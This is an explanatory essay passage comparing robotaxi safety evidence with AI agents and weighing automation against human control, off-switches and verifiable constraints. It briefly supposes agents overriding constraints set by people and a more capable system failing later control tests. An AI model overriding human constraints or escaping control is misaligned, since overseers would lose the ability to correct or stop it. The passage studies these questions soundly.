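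The mileage is too low to support a conclusion about deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as good as American drivers at avoiding deaths. Waymo's researchers also have an interest in the result, though the crash data come from reports the company had to file under a federal order.

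Crash rates also exclude failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a junction during a power cut. Even so, the differences in injury crashes are large, and only a very poor benchmark could fully account for them.

The comparison doesn't quite meet the first condition for level 5, because it is between the system driving alone and people driving alone. To show that intervention makes driving worse, Waymo would have to compare its cars with and without a person who could take over. The cars also have some human supervision, since remote staff respond to some of their queries.

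### Whether the record carries over to AI agents

A robotaxi can do great harm, but only by steering, braking or accelerating within a mapped area. An agent that can write code can take far more kinds of action, and new software or a new password can quickly add to them.

Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile. Researchers can divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with decades of human records. Nobody has an equivalent for office work. A "task" might be renaming a file or negotiating a lease, and few companies record how often their employees make mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder. The Centre's incident count can't be turned into a rate, partly because nobody knows which unit to divide by.

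The robotaxi record is useful because cars meet the same kinds of situation many times. If an agent processes 10,000 independent invoices without a serious error, its operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about three in 10,000, provided that future invoices resemble the past ones. But if she then asks it to renegotiate her supply contracts, its record on invoices is very weak evidence of how it will behave.

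Waymo's method can therefore carry over more easily than its result. An agent with a narrow job, a fixed set of tools and measurable failures could build up a similar record, and its operator could widen the job in stages. An agent with open-ended tasks would need a new record each time its work changed, and by definition nobody can list those changes in advance.

### High automation with high human control

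Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats the two as separate dimensions that can each be low or high. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because it has to work faster than the driver could react. Shneiderman recommends that designers usually aim for high levels of both, citing a digital camera as one example.

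| System | What it decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Digital camera | Focus and exposure | The subject, the framing, the moment and any setting the photographer overrides |
| Robotaxi | Speed, steering and when to give way | The destination and ending the ride (passenger); where and when cars operate (company) |
| Level-5 agent | The method, the sources and every step | The request, the agent's tools and access, and the off-switch |

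The camera example supports Shneiderman's claim. The camera makes several technical decisions in a fraction of a second, but the photographer can see the effect, change a setting and try again. She controls the purpose and can also correct individual decisions. This works because the camera's mistakes are usually visible and take almost no effort to fix.

A robotaxi passenger controls the purpose of the journey but can't correct the driving. The company sets the limits within which the car drives and can suspend the service. Control and automation are both high only if we count the company's control as well as the passenger's. The company exercises most of its control before or after a particular manoeuvre.

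The level-5 agent is a harder case. Its user chooses the task, and either the user or the developer can restrict its tools and access before it starts. Once it is running, the user can only stop it entirely, and can't adjust it the way a photographer adjusts exposure. If high human control includes being able to correct individual decisions, a level-5 agent can't provide it, because adding a way to correct them would make it a lower-level agent.

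Shneiderman's distinction therefore gives Mitchell and colleagues some support, because it suggests that a system can do a great deal of work automatically while a person can still correct it, as their second premise requires. But it also gives reason to doubt their assumption that a user always loses control when an agent gains it. Automatic focus, for example, takes a decision away from the photographer but leaves her freer to choose the picture.

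### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by randomly assigning the same tasks to the same agent at levels 3, 4 and 5, then comparing how much serious harm it causes and how valuable its work is at each level. If harm rose sharply at level 5 and the work barely improved, the case for full autonomy would be much weaker. If harm stayed the same or fell, the first premise of Mitchell and colleagues would be in doubt.

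The experiment would have to be large, because serious harm is rare. Researchers would need roughly 23,500 tasks at each level to detect an increase from one harmful task in 1,000 to two in 1,000, using the usual statistical thresholds. They would also need to run the experiment somewhere the harm could not spread, with human supervisors who behave as they would at work.

Mitchell and colleagues want a different kind of evidence, from methods that verify that agents stay within their intended limits and can't override constraints set by people. Such evidence would answer their main safety worry, but it couldn't justify full autonomy as they define it, because an agent that provably stays within its constraints isn't fully autonomous. It might make them more willing to accept some level-5 agents as Feng and colleagues define them, which have an off-switch and can have fixed limits. They would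 probably still want a person to be able to override individual decisions.

Russell has pointed to proposals backed by Finland and Norway. In September 2026 the two countries' leaders announced a declaration that calls for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail benchmarks for safety and control, Hindustan Times reports. Such tests could keep out some dangerous systems, but they couldn't fully answer a question about keeping power "forever", since no finite set of tests can rule out a later failure by a more capable system.

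Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose robotaxis cut a city's road deaths from 50 a year to 10, but three of those 10 die in situations that almost any human driver would have handled safely. Some people would point to the 40 lives saved, while others would object that the three who died had never agreed to bear a new kind of risk, particularly if they were pedestrians rather than passengers.

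Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap is partly about values. If a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, an autonomous weapon fails that requirement even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot. Mitchell and colleagues likewise insist that people must be able to say "no" when a system departs from human values and goals. Feng and colleagues would consider giving up that power during a task if using it demonstrably made the results worse. Anyone who would keep it regardless needs to decide how much worse a result they would accept.
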